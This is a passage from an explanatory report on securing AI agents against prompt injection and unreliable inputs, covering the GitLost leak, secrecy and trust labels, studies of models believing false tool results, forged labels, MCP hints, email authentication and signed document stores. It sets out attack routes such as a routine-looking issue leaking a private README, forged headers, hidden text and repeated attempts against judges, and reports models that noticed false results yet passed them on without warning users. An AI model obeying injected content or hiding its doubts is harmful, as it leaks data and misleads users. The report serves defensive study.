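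A maintainer has to lower the minimum to get such issues sorted. GitHub suggests "unapproved" for sorting a community's issues, and "none" for jobs such as spam detection, provided that someone reviews the output before it is applied. The "none" setting lets hostile issues reach the agent by design. A maintainer could instead read each issue first and add an approval label, but the GitLost issue was made to look routine, and a busy reviewer might well have approved it.

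Confidentiality labels are more useful here, because they don't depend on who wrote the issue. In the model that GitHub Next describes, data from a private repository carries a secrecy tag with the repository's name. Writing S for a set of secrecy tags, an agent may write to a destination only if

S(agent) ⊆ S(destination).

An agent with access to the private repository has that repository's tag. Because a public comment thread lacks the tag, the check blocks the agent's comment, however persuasive the issue was.

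This check would have stopped GitLost, but GitHub wasn't running it. GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter can't prevent leaks between repositories, because the software tracks secrecy without enforcing it.

Enforcing the rule as written would also block legitimate comments. An agent must hold a repository's tag before it can read anything there, so an agent with access to one private repository couldn't post any public comment, even one that used nothing private. FIDES is less restrictive, because its context label becomes stricter only as data enters the context.

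Under the FIDES policies, the result for GitLost would have depended on the issue's integrity label. FIDES lets a message out if the context is trusted or if every recipient may already read the data. The public may not read the private README, and the tool server labels all issues untrusted, so FIDES would have blocked the comment. But if a developer had translated "approved" as "trusted" and the issue had come from a maintainer's account, FIDES would have treated the leak as a disclosure the user intended and let it through.

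The rest of GitHub's design offered little protection against this leak. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that an agent can't write to GitHub directly. Instead, it proposes changes, and separate software checks that their type and number are allowed and removes any passwords and unwanted links. The leak took only one comment, which Noma's workflow allowed, and an ordinary README contains no password to remove.

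The simplest protection is to limit what the agent can reach. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Sasi Levi, who led Noma's research, blames a mismatch between where an agent's permissions lie and where its inputs come from. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* notes that the filter covers every repository the token can read unless a maintainer narrows it, and recommends restricting it to the current repository. With that setting, the gateway should have refused to fetch Noma's private file, whatever level the issue had.

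The other limit GitHub Next lists is a compromised maintainer account. If an attacker takes one over, the filter rates everything they post from it "approved". Once someone notices, the project can block the account, and an organisation can block it across all its workflows with a shared list. But the block covers only items the account wrote. If the attacker used the maintainer's account to merge a pull request from a second account, that pull request stays at "merged" until someone finds it.

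## How well language models judge reliability

GitHub's records show who wrote an item and who accepted it, but not whether it is true. A design that leaves that question to a model depends on how well the model can answer it. The error rates of Claude Code's classifier and Codex's reviewer don't measure this ability, because both assess actions, while an agent that reads the supplier's email in June has to decide whether to believe an account number.

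Several research groups have tested how well models judge reliability by giving them false information with no instructions attached. These tests show little about resistance to injected commands, since a model can be good at one and bad at the other. GPT-5.5 resisted every injection in the multi-agent AgentDojo tests, yet the closely related GPT-5.4 relayed about half the false search results it received in the first of the studies below.

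### False results from ordinary tools

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models tools, altered what the tools returned, and checked whether the false content reached the models' final answers. The models used web search to answer 418 factual questions, a second model (a "sub-agent") to summarise papers and novels, and a code executor to solve 300 arithmetic problems.

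For each search question, the researchers prepared three false answers: one plausible, one unrelated and one invented. When the question was who is chancellor of Germany, these were Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor; "11", the answer to a different question; and the name Teslan Fengrave. An editing model rewrote the search results so that the false answer fitted the surrounding text. In the sub-agent's summaries, the plausible version replaced one main claim with a false one. In the code executor, software multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half the problems.

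The study reports two rates:

adoption = P(false content in the answer | the tool returned it)

override = P(false content in the answer | the tool returned it, and the model was right without the tool)

A model counted as right without the tool if it answered correctly in at least two of three attempts. These are the means across the 14 models for plausible false content, in percent:

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption | Override |
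|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

The models adopted plausible search results at rates from 41.1% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) to 83.4% (GPT-5.4-nano). They adopted less plausible answers less often, at 36.9% for invented answers and 12.6% for unrelated ones, such as "11" in answer to a question about the chancellor.

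Some of this deference is reasonable. A model's knowledge ends at its training, and about a third of the questions had answers that change quickly. The editing also removed the correct answer from all the search results, so a second search couldn't expose the error and the model could check the results only against what it had learned in training. But the override rate was 53.9% even on questions whose answers never change. All 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

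Accepting a wrong result is harder to justify in arithmetic, because the answer doesn't depend on the date and the models could solve most of the problems themselves. GPT-5.4-mini solved 93.1% of the problems on its own, but it abandoned a correct answer about half the time when the code executor returned a wrong number. Six of the models adopted the wrong number 40.2% of the time on average when it came from the code executor, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied it in the prompt. For search results, it made little difference whether the information came from the tool or the user.

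The problem got worse when the model couldn't examine the original material. Yang and colleagues had seven models answer questions about long documents using a sub-agent's report, in which one decisive sentence had been made false. The models followed the false sentence 94.7% of the time. In another test, six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. They got more than 98% right when the tools returned correct results, and at most 26.2% when both tools returned false ones.

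More capable models did somewhat better. The researchers ran the plausible search test on four of them, with 90 questions each:

| Model | Correct without search | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These figures are rough because the test had so few questions. Claude Sonnet 5's true override rate could be from 14% to 55%. The test also counted a model as knowing an answer after one correct attempt, so a few of the "overridden" answers may have been lucky guesses. It didn't include newer models such as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

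### Doubts that never reach the user

Models that pass on a false result have often detected the problem. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning that six models wrote before giving the user a false answer. In the code executor runs, the two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of cases, and wrote down the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%. OpenAI and Google release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the lower figures for the GPT models (between 4% and 15%) may understate how often those models detected a problem.

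Across the search and code executor tests, only 4.2% of the answers containing false content included a warning to the user. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned in about half of its search answers that contained false content. Without that model, the figure was 1.5%.

An older test found the same gap with sources that should have looked suspicious. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so that no model could know the facts already. They had GPT-4o write documents about them in the style of particular websites, from Encyclopaedia Britannica down to fan fiction and unsigned conspiracy tracts, and gave each document a matching web address. The prompt told the models to discard untrustworthy sources. The table gives the percentage of failures, as a range across three kinds of bad source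 (4chan, fan fiction and unsigned documents):

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when the only source is bad | 99–100 | 37–71 | 96–100 | 99–100 |
| Choose the good source when two disagree | 10–28 | 3–16 | 1–7 | 1–28 |
| Leave the bad source out of a summary | 20–46 | 5–25 | 24–42 | 41–56 |

The models Ahdritz and Kleiman tested were fairly good at choosing between two sources but very bad at rejecting an unreliable source when there was no competing one. When asked directly, every model could identify the better source. While planning one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that fan fiction is "not a factual source", but then included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the documents were synthetic. Error rates were higher on pairs of real news articles, which resemble each other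 more in style.

The supplier's email falls between the first two tasks. The archive holds earlier messages with a different account number, so the agent has a conflicting source. But suppliers sometimes change banks, and the newer message is supposed to replace the older ones. Having learned to prefer Britannica to 4chan doesn't help a model choose between the two numbers, since both come from the same supplier's address.

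Models can also detect disagreement between documents without reflecting it in their answers. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.5 Flash whether a set of documents contained evidence both for and against a claim, and it was right 93% of the time. They then had three other models answer questions from documents that disagreed. About half the claims in the answers were supported by at least one document and contradicted by at least one other. Telling the models to write a balanced answer changed that share by less than two percentage points, and a stronger version of the instruction made one model slightly worse.

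### Misjudging a source and ignoring a correct judgement

A model may rely on an unreliable source because it misjudges the source, or because it judges the source correctly but doesn't act on that judgement. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that can distinguish these two causes.

In one study, researchers asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the share of Americans who gave a certain answer to a survey in 1973. They then told the model what figure a named news site had given, and asked again. The 132 news sites ranged from reliable to unreliable, by a score combining several sets of independent ratings. Across nearly 670,000 trials, the claimed figure was the true answer multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3, and the accuracy of a claim did not depend on the quality of its source.

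Let P₁ be the model's first answer, P₂ its second, T the truth and C the claim. The size of the change is

Δ = |P₁ − P₂|,

and the amount by which the claim improves on the first answer is

I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|.

Suppose the truth is 50 and the model first answers 40. A claim of 50 has I = 10 − 0 = 10, so the model should move towards it. A claim of 100 has I = 10 − 50 = −40, so the model should keep its answer. Source discernment is the rank correlation between Δ and the site's reliability score, and truth discernment is the rank correlation between Δ and I. Both run from −1 to 1, and a model would score 0 if it moved at random.

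Every model scored between 0.019 and 0.06 on source discernment. The models responded about twice as strongly to a site's popularity as to its reliability, although both effects were tiny. Truth discernment varied more, from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5.

To find the cause, Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to rate each site's reliability before answering again. The ratings were moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 with the independent scores. The prompt also told the models to move their answers further for more reliable sites, but the correlation between their ratings and how far they moved was 0.46, where 1 would mean they followed their ratings perfectly. Inaccurate ratings and the failure to follow them both contributed to the models' low source discernment, which reached only 0.089 against the independent scores even with this prompt.

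If a model misjudges sources, a company can supply better information, such as a record of where each item came from or a list of approved suppliers. That won't fix a model that already judges sources correctly but doesn't apply that judgement. In that case, either the model has to change or something else has to act on the information.

The benchmark has two limits. Its newest model is GPT-5, and it presents claims as a user's report of what a website said, which is weaker evidence than the web page itself. When the researchers instead presented the claims as search results to two small GPT models, source discernment stayed about as low.

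### The sources that models prefer

The near-zero scores on Learn2Discern don't mean that models are indifferent to sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed on one fact about a fictional person, place or product. They measured how the probability of an answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources:

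preference = P(answer A | tables with sources) − P(answer A | tables without sources).

All 13 models ranked sources consistently, and 11 of them put both government agencies and newspapers above both private individuals and social media users. The task differed from Learn2Discern's, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. A model needs only a rough sense of each kind of source to rank a government agency above an anonymous account, whereas Learn2Discern used only news sites, so a model had to know each site's reputation. Learn2Discern also set the source against the model's own earlier answer rather than against another source.

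Models could come to prefer a less credible source to a more credible one when the less credible one repeated its claim and the other made its claim only once. Schuster and colleagues reduced this bias by up to 79.2% with further training, while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. Without such training, a thief might benefit from sending the new account number several times.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found preferences for real brands in 12 models by attaching different names to content with the same meaning. Some of the preferences were sensible. Models chose papers attributed to the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when the subject was health and 19% of the time when it was computer vision. But preferences also depended on how the name was written. GPT-4.1-nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of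 the time under its full name and 53% of the time under its handle on X. With real news articles, the source often influenced the models' choices more than the content did, and instructions to disregard the source mostly failed.

In these experiments, the models respond to a name printed beside the text. They cannot confirm that the named organisation wrote it, and Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could impersonate trusted brands. Preferring good sources therefore protects an agent only if something other than the model has verified who the source is.

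### Labels that a model reads

The obvious next step is to give the model the label that software has recorded. Yang and colleagues attached source names, numerical reliability scores or the words "Low" and "High" to plausible false search results, and told six models to take the labels into account. The means across the six models were:

| Label on the false result | Adoption |
|---|---|
| No label | 75.4% |
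| Wikipedia | 72.4% |
| Reuters | 72.2% |
| Reddit | 72.0% |
| X | 71.1% |
| Reliability 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Reliability 0.50 | 71.8% |
| Reliability 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Low | 70.3% |
| High | 74.9% |

The "Low" label reduced adoption the most, but only by about five percentage points. The models barely distinguished Reuters from Reddit. The difference between scores of 0.10 and 0.95 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the benefit may not come from the label's content. In GPT-OSS-20B, the model that improved most, "Low" cut adoption from 81.4% to 67.2%, but "High" also cut it, to 74.6%.

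The effect of a label can depend heavily on the model. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, asked four models multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They then repeated each question with a sentence stating that a source "correct N% of the time" had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. This is how often each model abandoned a correct answer for that option:

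| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

With no hint, the four models answered only 43% to 59% of the questions correctly, so a source that really was right 90% of the time would usually deserve more weight than the model's own answer. Gemma used the stated reliability figure, which the experimenters had attached to a wrong option, so the results don't show that Gemma did worst. GPT-5.4 largely ignored the figure, which helped here but might hurt when the figure is accurate. Qwen followed a source that was usually wrong about as often as one that was usually right, which is hard to defend. Ravikiran and Vohra say that the results don't prove the models defer too much. They also switched off extended reasoning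 where they could, and the models might have done better with it.

Credentials without numbers also had a large effect, even though anyone can type them into an email. Across the four models, the sentence "A subject expert chose option X" led to a switch in 41.1% of cases, compared with 12.5% for a sentence saying that most people had chosen it.

A label that a model reads therefore works very differently from one that software enforces. In FIDES, an "untrusted" label on the March email stops the payment every time, however convincing the model finds the email. If the company instead shows the label to the model, the model weighs it against the email, the user's request and everything else in the context. It may follow the label, ignore it, or mention it in its reasoning and pay anyway. Zhang and colleagues' tests of privilege tags had a similar result for instructions.

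When a model treats labels as advice, a company's security also depends on which model the company uses. If it switched from Gemma to Qwen, the same reliability figures would stop working, even though its labels and policies had not changed.

A label shown to the model could still help where enforcement has nothing to block, such as when the employee asks only for the account number. But models rarely passed on their doubts in Yang's tests, so it would be safer for the software to display the label than to rely on the model for a warning.

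### What helped, and where it failed

Prompts made a modest difference. Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six models. The table gives adoption of false results, with accuracy on correct results in brackets:

| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) | 40.2% (99.8%) |
| Compare the result with what you know | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) | 31.2% (100.0%) |
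| Verify a conflicting result with more tool calls | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) | 30.4% (99.9%) |
| Tell the user about conflicts | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) | 38.6% (99.9%) |

The instruction to compare reduced adoption most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made the models reject some correct results. Verification avoided this problem, but its effect on adoption varied a lot between models. In the code executor test, it cut adoption by 29.1 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and had no clear effect for Gemma-4-31B. These figures may understate what verification can do in practice, because the experiment corrupted the extra tool calls as well. An agent that checked the supplier's number against a separate, uncorrupted record would have a better chance of catching an error.

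Reasoning before answering helped more. It lowered adoption of plausible search results from 81.9% to 63.1% in the smaller Qwen3 model and from 75.7% to 57.7% in the larger one. The smaller model's override rate fell from 75.2% to 38.5%. But reasoning didn't help the smaller model reject very large errors from the code executor. In the SMeL Test, the reasoning model o3 almost never declined to answer from a bad source, and its summaries included more bad material than those of GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first.

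Larger models were usually better at judging reliability. Gemma adopted plausible search results 78.9% of the time with 12 billion parameters and 66.0% with 31 billion. The larger of OpenAI's open models did slightly better with search and slightly worse with the code executor. Ahdritz and Kleiman found little benefit from size within the Gemma and Llama families. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones. They suggest that general reasoning helps models judge claims, while judging sites requires knowledge of particular outlets that training may not supply.

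Training models to resist false results has so far achieved little. Yang and colleagues trained three open models on preferred and rejected responses to the same false result. This reduced how often the models adopted false results by at most 4.7 percentage points. Training on examples of successful resistance instead raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate from 68.8% to 78.6%. The models were fairly small and the training was limited, so a large developer might do better.

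The most encouraging result comes from giving models a track record. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) showed six models a log of 20 weekly river forecasts from each of two fictional villagers, one of whom had been right 18 times and the other 10. When asked whom to consult, the models chose the better forecaster in 96% to 100% of trials. They also gave that villager's new forecasts 15 to 41 points more credence on a 100-point scale.

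Five models also gave the better forecaster much more credence on the hidden natural causes of village events, such as a recurring fever, while Llama 3.3 gave hardly any more. It isn't obvious which is right, since skill at predicting a river may not carry over to diagnosing a fever. An agent with the supplier's past invoices would also have to decide how far to extend its trust. Years of accurate invoices are good evidence about the supplier, but they are attached to an email address, and an agent that trusts the address would also trust a thief who got into the mailbox.

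## Forged labels and deceived judges

A thief who gets into the supplier's mailbox can send mail that receives the same trust label as the supplier's own. Other attackers may find a good label very easy or almost impossible to get, depending on who assigns it and what facts it is based on. To get past a runtime judge, an attacker needs an email that the judge model will accept, or one that prompts an action it will accept.

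### Where a forgery can happen

A trust label is easiest to forge when the sender writes it. For decades, the sender's software filled in an email's From line and receiving servers had no standard way to check it, so anyone could write to a company's accounts team under a supplier's address.

An attacker who can't write the label can put an imitation of it in the text. This works because models recognise roles largely by style, as Ye and colleagues found. A model may give an email written like its own reasoning some of the weight it gives its own conclusions. A false claim of permission can work too, as it did in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired emails.

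Enforcement software doesn't have this weakness as long as the label stays outside the text. Microsoft puts labels in a metadata field of each tool result, with a key that identifies the part of the result each label covers. Whoever writes an issue or an email controls its wording, but the server fills in the metadata. An untrusted email that contains the line "integrity: trusted" is therefore still labeled untrusted.

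Zhou and colleagues use types to similar effect. The agent's program can't turn a string into a "Trusted" value, whatever the string contains. Their file tools also accept only path values derived from a directory the developer has granted, so the type checker rejects a program that passes the text of a path instead. A few Haskell functions could get around these rules, so developers have to exclude them with a compiler setting.

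The protection ends if software prints the label into the model's context beside the text. The model then receives both as tokens, and an email can include a line in the same format as the real label.

Attackers can also mislead an honest labeller. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) cites PhantomText, an attack that hides text in ordinary document formats. A person who opens the file can't see the hidden text, but indexing software reads it. The attack succeeded 74.4% of the time across five major retrieval frameworks. A clerk who approved such a file would be vouching for text that differs from what the agent receives.

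An attacker who takes over a trusted account or system doesn't need to forge a label. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into the company's software during the build. The company then signed the software and sent it to customers as a normal update. Similarly, an attacker with a GitHub maintainer's account could post an issue that would be labelled as trusted.

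### Hints that a tool's developer writes

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server offers tools and a client runs the agent that uses them. Since March 2025 the server has been able to attach four hints to each tool:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | Possible use by a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something | true | Show a warning first |
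| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | It deals with an open range of outside parties | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

A tool with no hints therefore counts as the riskiest kind. According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, many servers supply no hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

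The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Otherwise a dishonest developer could mark a tool read-only and use it to delete files.

The protocol's developers disagreed about how useful an untrusted hint is. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the tool's display title. They compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. The blog post plays down the risk from titles, on the grounds that the worst result is a bad name on the screen. That seems to understate the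 risk if a person relies on the name when deciding whether to approve a call.

The defaults support Hosmer's position. All four are cautious, so a hint can change a strict client's behaviour only by relaxing it, which is what a dishonest developer would want. A strict client that ignores hints from unknown servers loses some convenience but no safety. The hints are more useful on a company's internal servers, where there are independent reasons to trust them.

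In practice, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it. This matters more if the hints drive a security policy. Microsoft suggests software could always allow tools marked read-only and closed to the outside world, allow read-only tools with outside access only when all their arguments are public, and refer destructive calls to the user. These rules save developers from writing a policy for each tool, but a developer could escape every check by falsely marking a tool read-only and closed.

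Honest developers can also disagree about a hint, because "outside" may mean beyond the company's network or beyond a single computer. Even an accurate hint describes only one tool. The Model Context Protocol post cites a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine. No hint on the calendar tool could have revealed the danger, because it came from the combination.

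Tool results in the Model Context Protocol can already carry notes about their intended audience, priority and date of modification, but the protocol has no standard field for trust. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI proposed one in SEP-1913, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations". Morrow's November 2025 summary, in the discussion of *SEP-1862*, lists markers for sensitive data, private data, outside content and malicious activity, and a field for attribution. The markers would stay with the data as it moved through a session, and each item in a mixed search result could have its own.

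The proposal has made little visible progress. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed it as a draft on 20 April 2026, and a draft must be reviewed and accepted before it becomes final. The July 2026 release did not include it, according to *Key Changes* (2026). The protocol's roadmap, published in August, gives scarce review time first to five priorities, which include agent identity but not tool annotations. The protocol may therefore get a standard way to identify the calling agent before it gets one to state how far to trust the data that comes back.

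Microsoft and GitHub put their labels in the protocol's general metadata field, where ordinary clients ignore them unless programmed to look for them. Adopting SEP-1913 would solve that problem, but the server would still write the labels, and each client would still have to decide which servers to trust.

Signatures wouldn't remove that decision either. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a draft that no standards body has adopted, proposes signing MCP messages and tool definitions. A client could then detect changes made to a tool's description in transit, but if the developer had signed a false hint, the signature would still be valid.

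### What a genuine email address proves

Email providers have worked on forged senders for about twenty years, and most large ones now run three checks:

| Check | What the receiving server does | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | Looks up which servers a domain permits to send its mail | The connecting server may send for the domain in the return address, which most readers never see |
| DKIM | Tests a digital signature against a key that the signing domain publishes | That domain signed the message, and nobody has changed the signed parts since |
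| DMARC | Compares the domains that passed SPF or DKIM with the domain in the From line | The domain that the reader sees is one that passed |

Written as a rule, a message passes DMARC if

(SPF passes and its domain matches From) or (DKIM passes and its domain matches From).

Without this comparison, a thief could pass both SPF and DKIM with their own domain and still write the supplier's address in the From line. DMARC also lets the supplier ask receiving servers to reject or quarantine mail that fails. If the supplier publishes no such request, a message that fails may still be delivered as usual.

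All three checks concern domains rather than people. A mail provider's server normally signs whatever a logged-in user sends, whoever is at the keyboard.

**Forged results.** The receiving mail server records the results of the checks in a header at the top of the message for later software to use. But a sender can add a forged header that reports a pass on every check. The internet standard for this header therefore requires the receiving organisation to delete any incoming copy of the header that falsely carries its own server's name. Later software should rely only on headers from servers it trusts. If a company skips the deletion and its indexing software takes trust labels from the header, senders can choose their own labels.

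The supplier's email could have come from any of these people:

| Sender of the March email | Result of the checks |
|---|---|
| A thief using the supplier's address from an unrelated server | DMARC fails |
| A thief using a domain one letter different from the supplier's | All three can pass, for the thief's domain |
| A thief logged in to the supplier's mailbox | All three pass |
| The supplier, reporting a real change of bank | All three pass |
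| The supplier, mistyping the new account number | All three pass |

Software can catch the lookalike domain by comparing it, character by character, with the domain in the supplier records. It needs the domain itself to do this, so a label that records "authenticated, from this domain" is more useful than one that records only "trusted".

Even improved versions of these checks could not distinguish the mailbox thief from the supplier, or the correct number from the mistyped one. The checks establish which domain sent a message, but the employee needs to know whether an account belongs to the supplier. A company that treats a DMARC pass as permission to change bank details is changing them without verifying who owns the account.

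### Signing the documents in a store

Signatures can also protect documents that an agent searches. Patil designed RAGShield for government agencies whose assistants answer questions about taxes and benefits. Each document enters the store with a record

A(d) = ⟨h, s, τ, k, t, σ⟩.

Here h is a hash of the text, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. The record also contains the source s, a trust score τ, an identifier k for the signing key, the time t, and the signature σ, which covers h, s and t. The signature doesn't cover the trust score, so software should calculate the score from the signed source rather than accept the one in the record.

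The trust scores range from 1.0 for official legal publications such as the Federal Register to 0.1 for unsigned material. Other agency publications score 0.8, and public comments score 0.3. Retrieval multiplies a document's similarity to the question by τ^α, where τ is the trust score and α sets how much trust counts. With α = 1, a public comment with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.27, while an agency publication with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.48, so the agency publication ranks higher even though it matches the question less closely. For legal and medical questions, the design also excludes anything with a trust score below 0.8.

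Patil tested the system on 500 Wikipedia passages and 200 questions. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

| Attacker | No defence | Provenance checks only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider adding unsigned documents | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Outsider with forged signatures | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Insider with a valid key | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Attacker hiding text in a validly signed document | 8.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
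| Insider who knows the defence and adds false supporting documents | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| Insider editing documents already in the store | | | 17.5 |

Provenance checks stopped every outsider but did not stop insiders from adding new documents. They stopped the hidden text only because the software also strips invisible characters before it computes the hash and blocks documents with too much hidden content.

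For attackers who cannot sign, Patil derives a limit on the success rate:

success ≤ (1 − p) × success without the defence,

where p is the share of documents with valid signatures. If every document is signed and the signatures can't be forged, the limit is zero, which is convincing. The formula is less convincing for a store that is half signed, because an attacker could concentrate on the questions that only unsigned documents answer.

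The full system stopped insiders' new documents by comparing them with existing ones. It flags a document if it is close in subject to an authoritative one but not identical, if few others support it, or if it differs greatly from the usual text on its subject. These checks again depend on content, and a genuine change of rules can also look like a contradiction. Patil expects a real policy change to appear in several official documents, but the supplier's real change of bank might appear in a single email, as the thief's false one would.

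The comparison failed when an insider edited 20 documents already in the store, changing one number in each, such as 1788 to 1789. The system ran these checks only on new documents, and the edits barely changed each text's numerical representation. Patil recommends recording the hash of every document so that any edit shows up, and requiring a new signature for each change. These measures would catch an insider who can edit documents but not one who can also sign them.

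The content checks also rely on the store being clean at the start. Attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time when 5% of the documents were already false, and 12.9% of the time when 10% were.

The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. With 200 questions, a true success rate of up to 1.9% could still produce no successes. Patil simulated the signatures with a secret key. Patil also designed the "adaptive" attacks, so nobody with an interest in breaking the system had tried. Most government documents don't have signatures yet, although the Federal Register does.

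Even a perfect signature would only link a document to a key. It couldn't establish that the text is true or that the signer had read it.

### Persuading a judge

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences for language models against adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had reported attack success rates near zero. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who adapts to it.

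Attacks succeeded less often in results from 2026, but some still worked. Paid testers who could revise their attacks on Guo and colleagues' model succeeded in 7.1% of assignments when a second copy of the model checked its responses. Claude Code's auto mode withstood all the attempts that Anthropic commissioned, but an outside researcher got past it the same month. The researcher ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate, but the contrast fits the earlier finding about fixed attacks.

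Small rates matter because an attacker can send another email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 7%, twenty independent attempts give the attacker a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker learns from each failure, which raises the chance, but a company that notices the failures can block the sender, which lowers it.

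A stranger can't get past a correct DMARC check or a sound signature by trying repeatedly, because every message from an unauthorised server fails. But the stranger can keep sending phishing emails to the supplier's staff until somebody gives away a password.

So when software derives trust labels from authenticated origin, a stranger will usually find it harder to get a trusted label than to persuade a judge. A dishonest tool developer gets the label without effort if the client accepts the tool's hints. Both defences are weak against the mailbox thief, whose messages already get a trusted label and who can use old invoices in the mailbox to copy the supplier's style and refer to a real order.

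A judge that never receives the email, like Claude Code's, may approve the payment without needing to be persuaded, because the employee did ask the agent to pay the supplier.

Using a label check and a judge together makes it harder for a stranger to attack an agent, but a company shouldn't multiply the two failure rates to estimate the risk. That calculation assumes the two fail independently, but a single break-in at the supplier can defeat both.

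### Finding and repairing the damage

A forged label can be hard to notice because the policy check passes and the log looks normal. The company may learn of the fraud only when the supplier asks why it hasn't been paid. Until then, every message the thief sends gets the wrong label, whereas a judge might have stopped some of them.

Once the company knows about the break-in, repair is fairly straightforward if the software has kept each item's origin. The company can search for everything that came from the mailbox after the break-in, lower those labels and list the payments that relied on them. A developer can also correct a faulty labelling rule. For instance, deleting forged email headers protects every later message, and reversing GitHub's draft rule for search results corrected the label for every mixed search at once.

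Developers can also discover that a judge missed an attack through a loss, or earlier through testing. The log may contain the verdict and even the model's reasons, but there may be no faulty line of code to correct. Developers can add an example to the training data or a sentence to the judge's written policy, then rerun old cases to measure the effect. They can't be sure the judge will catch a differently worded email, and the change may make it block more legitimate work. They also have to repeat the tests for each new model.

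After the supplier fraud, the company can use recorded origins to list the other emails that came from the stolen mailbox. But it can't work out from the judge's approval of one bad payment which other bad payments the judge would approve.

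## Labels that go out of date or get lost

When software labels an email in March and an agent reads it in June, the label may no longer be right, even if nobody forged it. Four kinds of change can cause this:

| Change | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the content behind an address | An attacker adds a step to a wiki page that the company approved last year | The approved version, or a hash of it |
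| The source's standing changes | A thief takes over a supplier's mailbox, or a manager leaves | A report of the break-in, or the current staff list |
| The permitted readers change | A contractor joins a chat channel | The current list of members |
| The facts move on | A supplier really does change banks | A later message that replaces the earlier one |

Without help from other software, a runtime judge has a fair chance of noticing a change only when the facts in a message have become outdated, because a later message with the new facts may be in the archive. A model that never received the original version of a page can't tell that the page was edited, and the text of a message stays the same when its sender turns out to be a thief or a new person joins the channel. Software has to fetch the missing fact in these cases, as some designs do by checking who can read a message just before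 sending it.

When a source loses its authority, some of what it wrote may still be reliable. If a manager leaves in May, the sales figures in her March report are as reliable as before, but her standing instruction to pay small invoices without asking is no longer valid. An agent can't record this difference with a single "trusted" label for everything she wrote.

### Whether models notice that facts have changed

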